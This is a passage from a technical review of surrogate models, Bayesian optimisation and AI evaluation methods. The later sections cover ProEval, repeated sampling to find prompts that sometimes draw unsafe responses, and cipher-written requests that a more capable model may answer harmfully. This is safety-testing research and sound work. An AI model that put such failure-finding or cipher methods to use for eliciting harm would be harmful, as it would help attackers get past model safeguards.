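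The correlations are moderate, though. A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27% of the variation in recall, and one of 0.36 for about 13%. So even a tester who knew the surrogate's log-likelihood on the top 1% could only roughly predict how successful a search would be.

One reason is that the acquisition function also matters. BioBO's other improvement kept the surrogate the same but changed the acquisition function to favour genes from the same biological pathways as the best genes found so far. With Achilles, this raised UCB's recall for interferon-gamma from 7.7% to 9.8%, almost as much as combining all three descriptions did.

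Random selection is a useful control because it ignores the surrogate, so a better surrogate can't make it more successful. If its success still correlates with the surrogate's accuracy, the reason may be that a search that happens to find more top genes gives its surrogate more of them to learn from. For interferon-gamma, the control's correlation on the top 1% is about zero, so this effect was probably not important. For IL-2 the correlation is 0.21, so the same effect may explain part of UCB's correlation of 0.52.

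The true results also determined which genes counted as the top 1%, so this score can help explain a finished search but can't guide a real one. It is also vulnerable to the forecaster's dilemma, which a proper weighted score over all the genes would avoid.

### When the type of surrogate explains the correlation

Bayesian optimisation relies on the surrogate's stated uncertainty, so better calibration seems likely to improve the search. A surrogate is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of results fall below its predicted 90th percentiles. Foldager, Jordahn and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, tested this on 128 invented functions and on six real problems of tuning machine-learning models' settings. Each search began with ten random measurements and then chose 90 more.

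They measured calibration error on 5,000 random test points, as the average squared gap between the stated and actual percentages. An error of 0.01 means a typical gap of about 10 percentage points. Across all the searches, higher calibration error went with higher total regret over the search, with a correlation of 0.28 on the invented functions and 0.42 on the tuning problems.

The averages for the tuning problems suggest a different explanation:

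| Surrogate | Total regret | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (ten neural networks) | 0.95 | 0.037 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 1.17 | 0.014 |
| Gaussian process | 1.60 | 0.014 |
| Bayesian neural network, large | 2.98 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian neural network, small | 3.49 | 0.103 |

The Bayesian neural networks were badly calibrated and did worse than random search, which had a total regret of about 2.7. Including them in the comparison creates a correlation between calibration and regret even if calibration makes no difference within any one type of model. The deep ensemble had the lowest regret, although its calibration error was more than twice the Gaussian process's.

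When Foldager and colleagues controlled for the type of surrogate, the correlations became −0.06 on the invented functions and −0.24 on the tuning problems. They describe the association as having disappeared, which is right for the invented functions. On the tuning problems, however, the sign reversed and the result was statistically significant (p = 0.026), with worse calibration going with slightly lower regret. This reversal deserves little weight, because a further analysis that also controlled for the problem found only weak, non-significant relationships.

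They also changed the calibration directly, by multiplying every standard deviation by the same constant. All the surrogates were overconfident to begin with, so a constant somewhat above 1 improved calibration, but it usually made the search worse. Making the surrogates even more overconfident did less harm and sometimes helped.

A larger standard deviation also makes the search explore more, so an increase in regret could come from too much exploration rather than from poor calibration. In UCB, for instance, doubling every σ has the same effect as doubling λ.

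Correcting the calibration during the search didn't help either. Total regret rose from 1.60 to 1.84 for the Gaussian process and from 0.95 to 1.15 for the deep ensemble. Foldager and colleagues attribute this to the small number of measurements. Even for a perfect surrogate, the share of results below its predicted median has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 independent measurements and 5 points with 100. A correction fitted to so few results can easily go in the wrong direction. The problem is worse in a search because the measurements are not independent.

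Li and colleagues cite this study in support of their findings. The two are compatible, but Foldager and colleagues measured calibration, not log-likelihood, and only over random inputs, so they didn't test whether calibration near the best candidates matters. They still consider calibration important, because the worst-calibrated types of surrogate gave the worst search results and large changes to the uncertainty did harm. They call for measures of calibration better suited to Bayesian optimisation.

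The study also gives reason to be cautious about correlations that pool different kinds of surrogate. Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by calculating correlations separately for each acquisition function and each way of combining gene descriptions.

### When the surrogate is wrong in one place

Whether global error predicts success can depend on where the existing measurements are. Candelieri and Archetti (2026), in *Wasserstein-enabled characterization of designs and myopic decisions in Bayesian Optimization*, arranged the measurements in three ways on 14 simple test functions. For each arrangement, they fitted a Gaussian process and measured the point where it predicted the best value. The table shows the correlation between the surrogate's RMSE over the whole input space and the improvement from that one measurement. A negative correlation means lower error went with more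 improvement.

| Existing measurements | Functions of one input | Functions of two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | −0.25 | −0.42 |
| Half of them near the best point | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Half of them near another point | 0.25 | −0.16 |

With evenly spread data, global accuracy helped somewhat. When half the data was near the best point, higher global error went with more improvement, although the result for two inputs could be due to chance. Candelieri and Archetti attribute this to such a surrogate rarely being wrong near the best point, even when it is badly wrong overall.

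That is plausible, but they didn't put the functions on a common scale. A function with a larger range of values tends to have both larger errors and larger improvements, which could produce a positive correlation by itself. The experiment also covers only one step of a search.

Conversely, a surrogate can have a low and steady global error but be wrong about the best region. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran Bayesian optimisation on an invented function of five inputs whose maximum is about 1. The surrogate's RMSE on 4,096 test points fell at first, then settled at 0.06 to 0.07 about halfway through the search. In the run they describe in detail, the surrogate still placed the best point in the wrong location, though someone watching the RMSE might have concluded that it had learned the function.

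In a second experiment, the function had a broad region, A, with a peak of 0.7, and a narrower, more remote region, B, with a peak of 1.0. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 searches of 332 measurements each. They left out one search that had found a third good region, and analysed the 19 whose surrogates ranked A above B. They then added a few new measurements to each search's data, refitted the surrogate and checked whether it now ranked B above A:

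| New measurements | Corrected with 1 | Corrected with 2 | Corrected with 5 | Corrected with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Near B | 13 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

The random measurements failed because they rarely land in a small region. Five measurements near B corrected the ranking every time, but the surrogate's global error didn't improve with it. A tester who watched only the global error would have missed both the wrong ranking and its correction.

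Zhang and colleagues chose these 19 runs because the surrogate was wrong in them, so the experiment doesn't show how common such mistakes are. They also knew where B was, which someone running a real search wouldn't.

Chemists looking for new materials often use surrogates to predict whether a crystal would be stable, meaning that its energy is below that of competing materials. As with failure boundaries, a small error near this threshold can do more harm than a large error far from it.

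Ma and Zhao report that in materials-science benchmarks, the models with the lowest average error didn't lead to the best discovery decisions. They also describe an automated laboratory, guided by such predictions, whose team reported making dozens of new compounds. Other researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of these compounds were misidentified or already known. Similarly, when surrogates are used to tune software, a more accurate one often leads to settings that are no better, and sometimes to worse ones.

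### Which score predicts regret

Ma and Zhao compared scores on three tasks in which the result of every option was known. The first was to choose among 1,152 sets of training settings for a model of diabetes data, and the second was to choose among 576 sets for a classifier of breast cancer data. The third was to choose among the 15,625 neural network designs in NAS-Bench-201, a public table that lists each design's accuracy at recognising images.

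Ma and Zhao trained 432 surrogates of six types. For each task, they trained 72 on a representative sample of the options and another 72 on options from the worse half only. The second group imitates a common situation in design, where past data contain few good examples. Ma and Zhao then used each surrogate to pick the option with the highest prediction from each of many random pools of 100, and calculated the average regret.

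They tested R², a pair score and a selection score. The pair score is how often the surrogate reverses the order of two random options that differ by more than a tolerance. The selection score is how often one fresh random option beats the surrogate's choice from a pool by more than the tolerance, and it comes from the audit for missed candidates that they analysed mathematically. The table shows each score's rank correlation with regret, with signs set so that higher is better.

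| Task and training data | Selection score | Selection score, 120 rounds | Pair score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Diabetes, worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Breast cancer, representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Breast cancer, worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Network designs, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
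| Network designs, worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The selection score did best every time. This is not very surprising, because the score tests whether the surrogate makes a good choice from a pool, which is nearly what regret measures. Ma and Zhao acknowledge this, and call the high correlation "calibration, not clairvoyance". The column for 120 rounds is more relevant to practice, because it shows what a team could learn from a limited number of measurements.

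Even 120 rounds take up to 240 measurements, since each round measures the chosen option and a fresh one. For the breast cancer task, that is 42% of the measurements needed to cover every option. Taking that many would make sense only if the team planned to reuse the surrogate many times.

R² was a reasonably good guide on the diabetes task, a somewhat worse one on the breast cancer task, and a poor one only for the network designs. A team that had used it successfully on smooth problems with few settings might therefore trust it too much elsewhere, because they could not tell from its value whether it was informative.

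These correlations also pool six types of surrogate, so differences between types could explain some of the correlation between R² and regret, as in Foldager and colleagues' study. The same is true of the selection score, but it matters less there because the score is so close to the outcome.

### Surrogates that look the same to a random test

Some surrogates that seemed almost identical made very different choices. Ma and Zhao fitted two ridge regressions (simple linear models) to the breast cancer task in the same way. A passive audit would find that 24.7% of one surrogate's predictions and 25.2% of the other's were too high by more than the tolerance. But when selecting from pools of 1,000 options, the first surrogate never selected an option it had over-predicted, and the second always did.

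The difference depends on a few options. The task has only 576 options, so a pool of 1,000 drawn at random with replacement includes the one the surrogate rates highest 82% of the time. If the surrogate's few highest predictions are sound, it nearly always passes, however bad the rest are. "Failure" here also means that the chosen option was worse than predicted, not that a better one was available.

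The diabetes task gave a similar split. Ten ridge regressions each predicted too high a value between 28% and 33% of the time. In pools of 1,000, four of them chose an over-predicted option more than 97% of the time, five less than 1% of the time, and one 13% of the time.

Random forests and nearest-neighbour models, which predict by averaging known results, over-predicted at similar rates, but the options selected using them were almost never over-predicted. A likely reason is that an average can't exceed the best result in the training data, whereas a linear model can extend an upward trend well beyond that data.

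This suggests a warning sign that is easy to compute, which is how far the surrogate's highest prediction exceeds the highest result in its training data. Of 60 ridge regressions, 20 were bad, meaning that they usually chose over-predicted options. When each bad surrogate was paired with each good one, the bad one had the larger excess in 99.6% of pairs. For 60 surrogates made of boosted decision trees, the figure was 37%, no better than guessing. That estimate is rough because only seven of those surrogates were bad, but Ma and Zhao found no warning sign that worked for both types.

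Safety margins can have the same weakness. A common method is to measure some random options, find how far the surrogate over-predicts them, and subtract a margin large enough to cover about 80% of the errors. Ma and Zhao tested this method on 16 surrogates with 120 measurements. It worked as intended on new random options, where true values fell below the adjusted prediction 12% to 23% of the time. For options chosen from pools of 100, the rate ranged from 0% to 99%.

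They also took 120 measurements of options that the surrogate had chosen, and used the results to set a minimum value for future choices. The true value then fell below this minimum only 4% to 15% of the time. The number of measurements was the same, so the improvement came from testing the surrogate on the kind of option it would choose.

In another experiment, the program measured the options it suggested instead of relying on the surrogate's predictions. On the diabetes task, it reached a target quality after 94 measurements with a surrogate trained on representative data, compared with 204 for random search. With a surrogate trained on the worse half of the data, it did worse than random search for most of the 340 measurements, but it still reported only measured results. When it relied on the same surrogate without checking, it reported 0.43 for an option whose true value was 0.34.

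### Choosing what to label

Active learning chooses which inputs to label for training, so it could make a surrogate more accurate where accuracy matters. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) chooses the input whose label should reveal most about the model's parameters, while EPIG (expected predictive information gain) chooses the one whose label should reveal most about the model's predictions on a stated set of target inputs.

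For a yes-or-no result, BALD selects cases where plausible versions of the model disagree. If every version gives failure a 50% chance, the label gives no evidence about which version is right. If half the versions give failure a 5% chance and half give it 95%, the label will be strong evidence for one half over the other.

For a Gaussian process, both methods have simple formulas. Let σ be the surrogate's standard deviation at a candidate, s the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and ρ the correlation that the surrogate expects between measurements of the candidate and a target input. The expected information gains are

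BALD = ½ ln(1 + σ²/s²)

EPIG = −½ ln(1 − ρ²), averaged over the target inputs

Suppose the noise is 0.5 and there is a single target. Candidate P has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.1 with the target. Candidate Q has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8.

| Candidate | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.42 | 0.005 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.51 |

EPIG chooses Q, while BALD chooses P because the surrogate's predictions are less certain there, even though the result would reveal almost nothing about the target.

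EPIG therefore suits a region that the tester can define by its inputs, such as all questions about pathogens. It is less useful for finding the best candidates, because nobody knows in advance which inputs to target. Li and colleagues, who included neither method in their experiments, describe both as pure exploration because neither favours candidates with high predicted values.

Ma and Zhao tested whether it is better to label the candidates with the highest predictions, since those are the ones that matter. They used an invented set of 12,000 candidates, each with eight features, only two of which affected its value. The best candidates formed a broad plateau, and three lower peaks could mislead a search.

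The aim was to certify the surrogate for choosing from pools of 100, by showing that at most 10% of its choices would fall short of the best by more than 5% of the full range of values. The fewest labels needed were 600 when the training labels were chosen at random and 1,800 when they went to the candidates with the highest predictions. Labelling the most uncertain candidates did about as well as random labelling. Splitting the labels equally between the highest predictions and random candidates was much less efficient than random labelling.

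A surrogate can choose well from any pool only if it recognises good candidates everywhere and rules out the misleading ones. In a version with only the two relevant features, some searches got stuck on a lower peak, kept adding labels there and left the true plateau unexplored.

One surrogate needed three times as many training labels as the other (1,800 against 600), but each then needed 6,742 measurements for its audit. The totals were therefore 8,542 and 7,342, a difference of 16%. Even the smaller total is 61% of the 12,000 measurements needed to cover every candidate. Ma and Zhao repeated each method only three times, on a problem designed to contain decoys.

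The result also doesn't show that Bayesian optimisation should label at random. The losing method always chose the highest predictions, without a bonus for uncertainty like the one in UCB. The aim was also to train a surrogate that would be reliable on many future pools. A chemist who needs only one good recipe might still find it sooner by trying the most promising ones.

Checking the highest predictions first worked much better than checking random candidates for repairing a surrogate. Ma and Zhao began with perfect predictions and raised some of them by twice the tolerance, which made the surrogate fail its audit. Replacing predictions with true values, starting from the highest, restored the certificate after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting random candidates had not restored it in any of the cases after 6,400.

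All the errors in that experiment were over-predictions, which push candidates towards the top of the list, where this method searches first. The method would be much slower to find a good region that the surrogate wrongly rates as poor, like region B in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

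## Experiments with surrogates that predict an AI system's failures

A surrogate needs examples of failures to learn to predict them, and a well-trained AI system may produce hardly any. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 attempts at standing. The humanoid had learned to stand in 300,000 attempts, so collecting enough falls to train a surrogate would have taken more attempts than training the humanoid.

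Uesato and colleagues solved this problem by learning from weaker versions of the same system. Early in training the humanoid fell often, and the training records listed its starting posture each time. They trained a neural network on those records to predict the chance of a fall from any posture. To find a failure, they drew a batch of random postures, ran the fully trained humanoid only from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeated this until it fell. They did the same for a simulated car, where the starting condition was the shape of the track and a failure was a collision with a wall.

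Random testing needed a median of 1,000 runs to find a crash and 110,000 to find a fall. With the surrogate, the medians were 5 and 33, and the median speed-ups were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. For the humanoid, retrying the postures that had led to falls in training took about 10,000 runs to find a fall.

This kind of surrogate can be very wrong about how often the finished system fails and still be useful. Suppose the early humanoid fell 10% of the time from twisted postures and 0.1% of the time from upright ones, and the finished one falls a thousand times less often from both. A surrogate that had learned the early rates would overstate every failure probability a thousandfold, but the search would still try the twisted postures first. Uesato and colleagues also used the surrogate to choose a distribution for importance sampling, which stays the same when every prediction is multiplied by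 the same constant.

The method depends on the finished system failing in the same kinds of situation as the weaker ones. Uesato and colleagues call this their key assumption and say that the method is insufficient if the new failures look nothing like the old ones. Their weaker systems came from earlier stages of the same training, so the assumption is about as likely to hold as it can be. It is less likely to hold for a language model when the past data come from other companies' models.

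### How ProEval chooses prompts

ProEval, the Google DeepMind framework, relies on this kind of transfer between language models. A prompt's score is 1 if the model under test (the target) fails and 0 if it passes. The simplest version starts from a table of other models' scores on the same prompts:

1. For each prompt, compute the share of the other models that failed. This is the surrogate's starting prediction.
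2. For each pair of prompts, compute the covariance of the scores, which is positive if the models that fail one tend to fail the other.
3. Run the target on one prompt and update the predictions for all the others.
4. Choose the next prompt and repeat.

Suppose four of ten earlier models failed a certain prompt, and the same four failed a second prompt. The surrogate initially predicts 0.40 for both. If the target fails the first prompt, the prediction for the second rises to 0.91 (assuming a noise variance of 0.05). If failures on the two prompts had been unrelated, the prediction for the second would have stayed at 0.40.

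When nobody has run other models on the same prompts, ProEval instead uses text embeddings to measure similarity. It can use the embeddings unchanged ("raw") or first adjust them to fit results from other benchmarks ("tuned").

There are two rules for choosing the next prompt. The rule for estimating the average score comes from **Bayesian quadrature**, which treats the average itself as an uncertain quantity. The estimate is the mean of the surrogate's predictions over all M prompts. Its variance is

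V = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where k is the surrogate's covariance between two prompts. The rule picks the prompt whose result would lower V the most. Let c(x) be the average covariance between prompt x and all the prompts, σ²(x) the variance at x, and s² the noise variance. Then

reduction in V = c(x)² / (σ²(x) + s²)

For example, suppose the estimated average has a standard deviation of 7.07 percentage points. An ordinary algebra problem and a trick question each have a variance of 0.10, and the noise variance is 0.05. The algebra problem has an average covariance of 0.02 with the benchmark, and the trick question has 0.002. Testing the algebra problem would lower the standard deviation to 4.8 points, while testing the trick question would lower it only to 7.05. The rule therefore picks the algebra problem, even if the surrogate predicts a 90% chance that the system will fail the trick question.

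The observed scores don't appear in this formula, just as the prospector's results didn't affect the standard deviation. Huang and colleagues note that a tester could therefore choose a whole batch of prompts before running any of them. But it also means that the rule doesn't favour prompts the target is likely to fail. If the target fails one prompt, the rule doesn't become more likely to select similar ones.

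The other rule, for finding failures, does use the scores. It picks the prompt with the largest variance among those for which μ(x) + βσ(x) reaches the failure threshold. With β = 0 and a threshold of 0.5, the trick question qualifies, while an algebra problem with a predicted failure rate of 10% does not. When the target fails a prompt, the predicted failure rates for related prompts rise, so more of them qualify. Boundary-seeking designs such as AK-MCS would also test prompts just below the threshold.

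### How well ProEval estimates the average

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on nine benchmarks. Five benchmarks covered mathematics, yes-or-no reasoning, law and questions about images. The other four were safety datasets on which the models rated content, and a rating counted as a failure if it disagreed with human raters. None of the benchmarks measured how often a model itself produces harmful output.

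The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a budget of 1% of each benchmark, or 7 to 20 prompts. Averaging their results over the nine benchmarks gives:

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Benchmarks where it beat random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a random sample | 6.7 | – |
| Other models' scores, random prompts | 2.7 | 9 |
| Other models' scores, chosen prompts | 1.5 | 9 |
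| Tuned embeddings, chosen prompts | 7.3 | 4 |
| Raw embeddings, chosen prompts | 10.6 | 2 |

Most of the improvement came from having the other models' scores, and choosing the prompts carefully added a smaller gain. Without the other models' scores, the surrogate did slightly worse on average than no surrogate. Four versions of an older method, which used simpler surrogates and importance sampling, had average errors between 7.1 and 8.1 points.

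Huang and colleagues report that competing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many samples as ProEval to get within one point of the true value. When ProEval could use other models' scores, it often needed only one or two prompts. One or two results give little information about a model, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the other models' scores. This works when the model being tested resembles the others, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

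The method can be very inaccurate when the target model is unusual. For Gemma 3 12B, a smaller and weaker model, its estimate of the failure rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 points for a random sample of the same size. For the much stronger Claude 4.5 Opus, the version that uses other models' scores did worse than random sampling on four of the nine benchmarks.

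To guard against this, ProEval groups models by their scores on other benchmarks and learns only from those in the target's group. If the group contains fewer than three other models, it gives no estimate. In 78 experiments, this rule withheld 17 estimates, and the rest had an average error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.9 without the rule. But the average error was only 2.8 points when ProEval learned from every other model, without grouping or withholding estimates. A stricter rule, which allowed an estimate only when some earlier model's scores closely tracked the target's, reduced the error to 1.7 points but withheld 42 of the 78 estimates.

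Huang and colleagues also prove that the estimate is unbiased and has a bounded error. The proof assumes that the target's scores come from the same distribution as the earlier models' scores, an assumption that fails for an unusual target. The bound is informative only when there are more earlier models than prompts, but the experiments had at most 16 models and at least 700 prompts.

Estimating a failure rate to within one percentage point is also not much help when failures are rare. If a model fails on fewer than 1% of prompts, an estimate of zero is always within one point. Claude 4.5 Opus has a failure rate nearly this low on GSM8K. Random sampling's error was 2.7 points in every run, so evidently none of the samples contained a failure and the true failure rate was 2.7%. ProEval's error when using other models' scores was 3.2 points, more than the failure rate itself.

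### How well ProEval finds failures

Huang and colleagues tested the search for failures on school mathematics questions and on yes-or-no reasoning questions from the StrategyQA benchmark. The target was again Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each run used 100 questions. The target failed far more questions when ProEval picked them from the existing benchmark than when they were picked at random. The table shows these failure rates alongside the same surrogates' errors in estimating the average.

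| Surrogate | StrategyQA: error in average | StrategyQA: failures among picks | GSM8K: error in average | GSM8K: failures among picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 6.2 | 17.3% | 4.0 | 7.0% |
| Raw embeddings | 12.8 | 48.0% | 1.8 | 30.0% |
| Tuned embeddings | 2.2 | 46.0% | 4.4 | 28.0% |
| Other models' scores | 1.1 | Not tested | 1.3 | Not tested |

On StrategyQA, the surrogate with raw embeddings found slightly more failures than the one with tuned embeddings, although its error in estimating the average was about six times as large. It also found nearly three times as many failures as random picking, although its error on the average was twice that of a random sample. This fits the earlier theory, since an error shared by all the predictions shifts the estimated average without changing the ranking.

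On GSM8K, however, raw embeddings were better at both tasks. The experiments never used the surrogate that best estimated averages, the one built from other models' scores, to search for failures. So it is still unknown whether the surrogates that are best at estimating the average are also best at finding failures. The comparison covers only two surrogates on two benchmarks, and each error in the average comes from a single run.

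The failures that ProEval picked were more alike than those found at random. They scored between 0.70 and 0.75 on a measure of text diversity, while the random failures scored 1.00.

An existing benchmark contains a limited number of questions that the target fails, so ProEval can also have a language model write new questions. It shows that model several existing questions that the surrogate predicts the target will fail, and asks for a harder one in the same style. In mathematics, the target failed 27.7% of the new questions when the examples were chosen using a surrogate with raw embeddings, compared with 6.3% when the examples were random and 7.3% when there were none. For yes-or-no questions, the corresponding figures were 40.3%, 22.3% and 30.3%.

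A further version assigns each question a topic, favouring topics that have produced failures or have seldom been tried. This made the questions more varied, but with raw embeddings only 26.0% of the yes-or-no questions caused a failure, fewer than with no guidance. The guided methods kept a clear advantage against GPT-5, a harder target. The best of them found failures in 18.9% of yes-or-no questions and 20.5% of mathematics questions, compared with 5.1% and 3.2% without guidance.

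Some of these failures come from errors in the reference answers, which were written by the same model that wrote the questions. Huang and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and found that 8 had wrong reference answers. The target also answered seven of those eight questions incorrectly, often in the same way, so they argue that the reported failure rates are, if anything, too low.

That argument depends on every question having an answer, and some don't. In one of their published examples of a failure, a quiz player answers 15 questions and gets exactly three times as many right as wrong, which is impossible in whole numbers. Another gives a man's age as 40 and then describes a younger person in two ways, one implying an age of 25.5 and the other 13.3. A search for questions that the target gets "wrong" will also tend to find questions that nobody can get right, much as a search for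 the best recipe tends to find one that the surrogate overrates.

### Prompts that fail only on repeated runs

Huang and colleagues set the target model to give the same answer every time it received the same prompt in their search for failures. In ordinary use, a model may refuse a dangerous prompt once and comply the next time. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many such prompts a short test misses. They ran two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. They collected 5 responses per prompt in one run and 150 in another.

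| | Qwen, 5 responses | Qwen, 150 responses | Gemma, 5 responses | Gemma, 150 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe response | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

Increasing the number of responses per prompt from five to 150 hardly changed the average, because five responses to each of 5,694 prompts already make a sample of more than 28,000. But it doubled the number of prompts known to be dangerous for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma. If a prompt produces an unsafe response 1% of the time, five responses have a 5% chance of including one, and 150 responses have a 78% chance. For a prompt that fails one time in a thousand, the chances are 0.5% and 14%, so even the longer run probably missed many such prompts.

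Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of computation, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a surrogate to choose which prompts should get the extra runs. The surrogate uses boosted decision trees to predict a prompt's failure rate from its embedding and 35 simple text features, such as length and readability. They trained it only on the five-response run. They scored each prompt with a surrogate trained without any prompts that had the same intent, so that the prediction couldn't rely on paraphrases of that prompt.

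They then ranked the prompts with no failures in five responses by the surrogate's prediction and looked at the top 10%. For Qwen, 201 of these 493 prompts (40.8%) failed in the longer run, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had passed the short test. The ratio of these two rates, the **lift**, was 2.54 (95% confidence interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, 40 of 561 failed, a lift of 1.87 (1.34 to 2.36).

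A perfect ranking would have had a lift of 6.2 for Qwen and 10 for Gemma. The surrogate therefore shortens the search, for Qwen from about 930 responses per dangerous prompt to about 370. But a low score doesn't establish that a prompt is safe, as Broadwater and Broadwater say themselves. Three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's were outside the top 10% of the ranking.

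Much simpler methods did almost as well:

| Ranking method | Lift, Qwen | Lift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, embedding and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Boosted trees, all features | 2.50 | 2.06 |
| Similarity to the five nearest prompts that failed | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of the 20 nearest prompts that failed | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |

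The boosted trees and the five nearest failures differ by 11 prompts out of 493 for Qwen and 4 out of 561 for Gemma. A tester could therefore get most of the benefit without training a surrogate, by looking near the failures already found. The same tests on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, gave results in the same direction but involved too few hidden failures to add much evidence. One condition had only two, and the top 10% contained one of them.

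All of these labels came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses without seeing GPT-4o-mini's labels and agreed with it on 80.0% of them. The researcher agreed with 81% of its failure labels, and it identified 76% of the failures that the researcher marked.

Counting prompts that *ever* fail is very sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 3,900 harmless responses, 3.8% of completely harmless prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 responses, which is the share of hidden failures reported for Gemma. The lift shows that the judge's verdicts are not random noise, but a judge that repeated the same mistake on similar prompts would also produce a lift.

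The ranking also depends on having failures to learn from. The short run with Qwen yielded 771 failing prompts, but a short run may yield none when harmful outputs appear only after thousands of samples.

### Predicting a model that is better than the earlier ones

Developers most need to test new models, which are usually better than the models in the past data. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined whether surrogates still work for these better models. It compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. Each method had to predict a new model's accuracy on the whole benchmark after running it on only 50 questions.

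One test split the models at random into old and new. The other used the worst half as the old models and the best 30% as the new ones. The table shows the average error in percentage points, and its last column gives results with 200 questions instead of 50.

| Method | New models similar to old | New models better than old | Better than old, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
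| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Item response model | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Sample mean with a surrogate correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression methods learn how the old models' answers to the sampled questions relate to their full scores. They were the best methods when the new models were similar to the old ones, and among the worst when the new models were better. Quadrupling the number of questions barely helped, which suggests the error was systematic. A likely cause is that this type of regression pulls its predictions towards the average of its training data, and no model in those data was as good as the new ones. When the new models were better, the item response model (which gives each question a difficulty and each model an ability) did much better than the regression methods, but slightly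 worse than a plain random sample.

The correction in the last row, called augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method that beat random sampling on average when the new models were better. Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and suppose the new model gets 90% of the 50 sampled questions right. The surrogate had predicted 80% on those questions and predicts 76% on the other 950. The sample was therefore probably a little easier than the rest, and the corrected estimate is

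90% + 0.95 × (76% − 80%) = 86.2%

The factor 0.95 is the share of questions not sampled. The surrogate was ten points too low on the sample, but this doesn't affect the estimate if it is equally low on the rest. A useless surrogate adds noise to the estimate but does not bias it, because the real results correct the surrogate's errors. But with 200 questions, the corrected estimate was only 2% better than the mean of a random sample.

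A newer paper, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), found a similar result. It also trained on weaker models and tested on the top 30%, and random sampling beat every method except the same correction, whose lead was within the margin of error. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) proposes a method that can learn from earlier models even if each answered different questions. This makes past data easier to collect, but the predictions still depend on earlier models.

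By this standard, ProEval has not been fully tested on new models. Huang and colleagues treated Gemini 2.5 Flash as a model with no past results, but the other models whose scores they used included later and stronger ones, such as Gemini 3 Pro. The average error with those scores rose only from 1.5 to 1.9 points.

### Why a new model can fail where older ones did not

Earlier models' failures help predict a new model's failures because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Huang and colleagues found positive correlations between every pair of models on two benchmarks. But Zhang and colleagues found that almost every prediction method except random sampling became less accurate as the new model's pattern of right and wrong answers diverged from the old models' patterns. Huang and colleagues mention that a model might have failures of its own if its architecture or safety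 training is different.

Greater capability can lead to new harmful outputs. An older model that can't read a request written in a cipher can't give a harmful answer to it, but a newer model that can read the cipher might. The absence of harmful answers from the older model on such prompts would therefore be poor evidence about how the newer one will respond.

In ProEval's formulas, a prompt that every earlier model passed has a starting prediction of 0, zero variance and zero covariance with every other prompt. No result on any other prompt can then change its prediction. Testing the prompt would not reduce the uncertainty in the average, so the rule for averages does not favour it, and the rule for failures excludes it because its predicted score is below the threshold. The surrogate therefore assigns no uncertainty to a prompt on which it has perhaps 15 results. Even if the new model were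 a random draw from the same population as the 15 earlier ones, 15 passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

Surrogates that use embeddings don't have this false certainty. After one failure on a request written in a cipher, they can raise their predictions for similar requests. But someone has to find the first failure, and a surrogate trained on older models gives no reason to look there. ProEval's check for unusual models might not help either, because it compares models on other benchmarks. A model with ordinary results in mathematics and law would pass that check, even if it answered every dangerous request in a cipher.

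## Experiments that estimate very rare harmful outputs

A harmful output can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because the model seldom produces it even when given a prompt that can cause it. Suppose a model gives one harmful response per million uses. One prompt in a million might cause it every time, or every prompt might cause it once in a million tries. If r(x) is the chance that prompt x gets a harmful response, the failure probability is the average of r(x) over the prompts people send, which is one in a million in both cases.

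The remedies differ, though. If one prompt always causes the failure, blocking that prompt solves the problem, but an attacker who finds it first can get a harmful response at will. If every prompt occasionally causes the failure, blocking one prompt won't help, and anyone willing to ask a million times will probably succeed. A test that takes one response per prompt can't distinguish these situations.

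### One request, 10,000 responses

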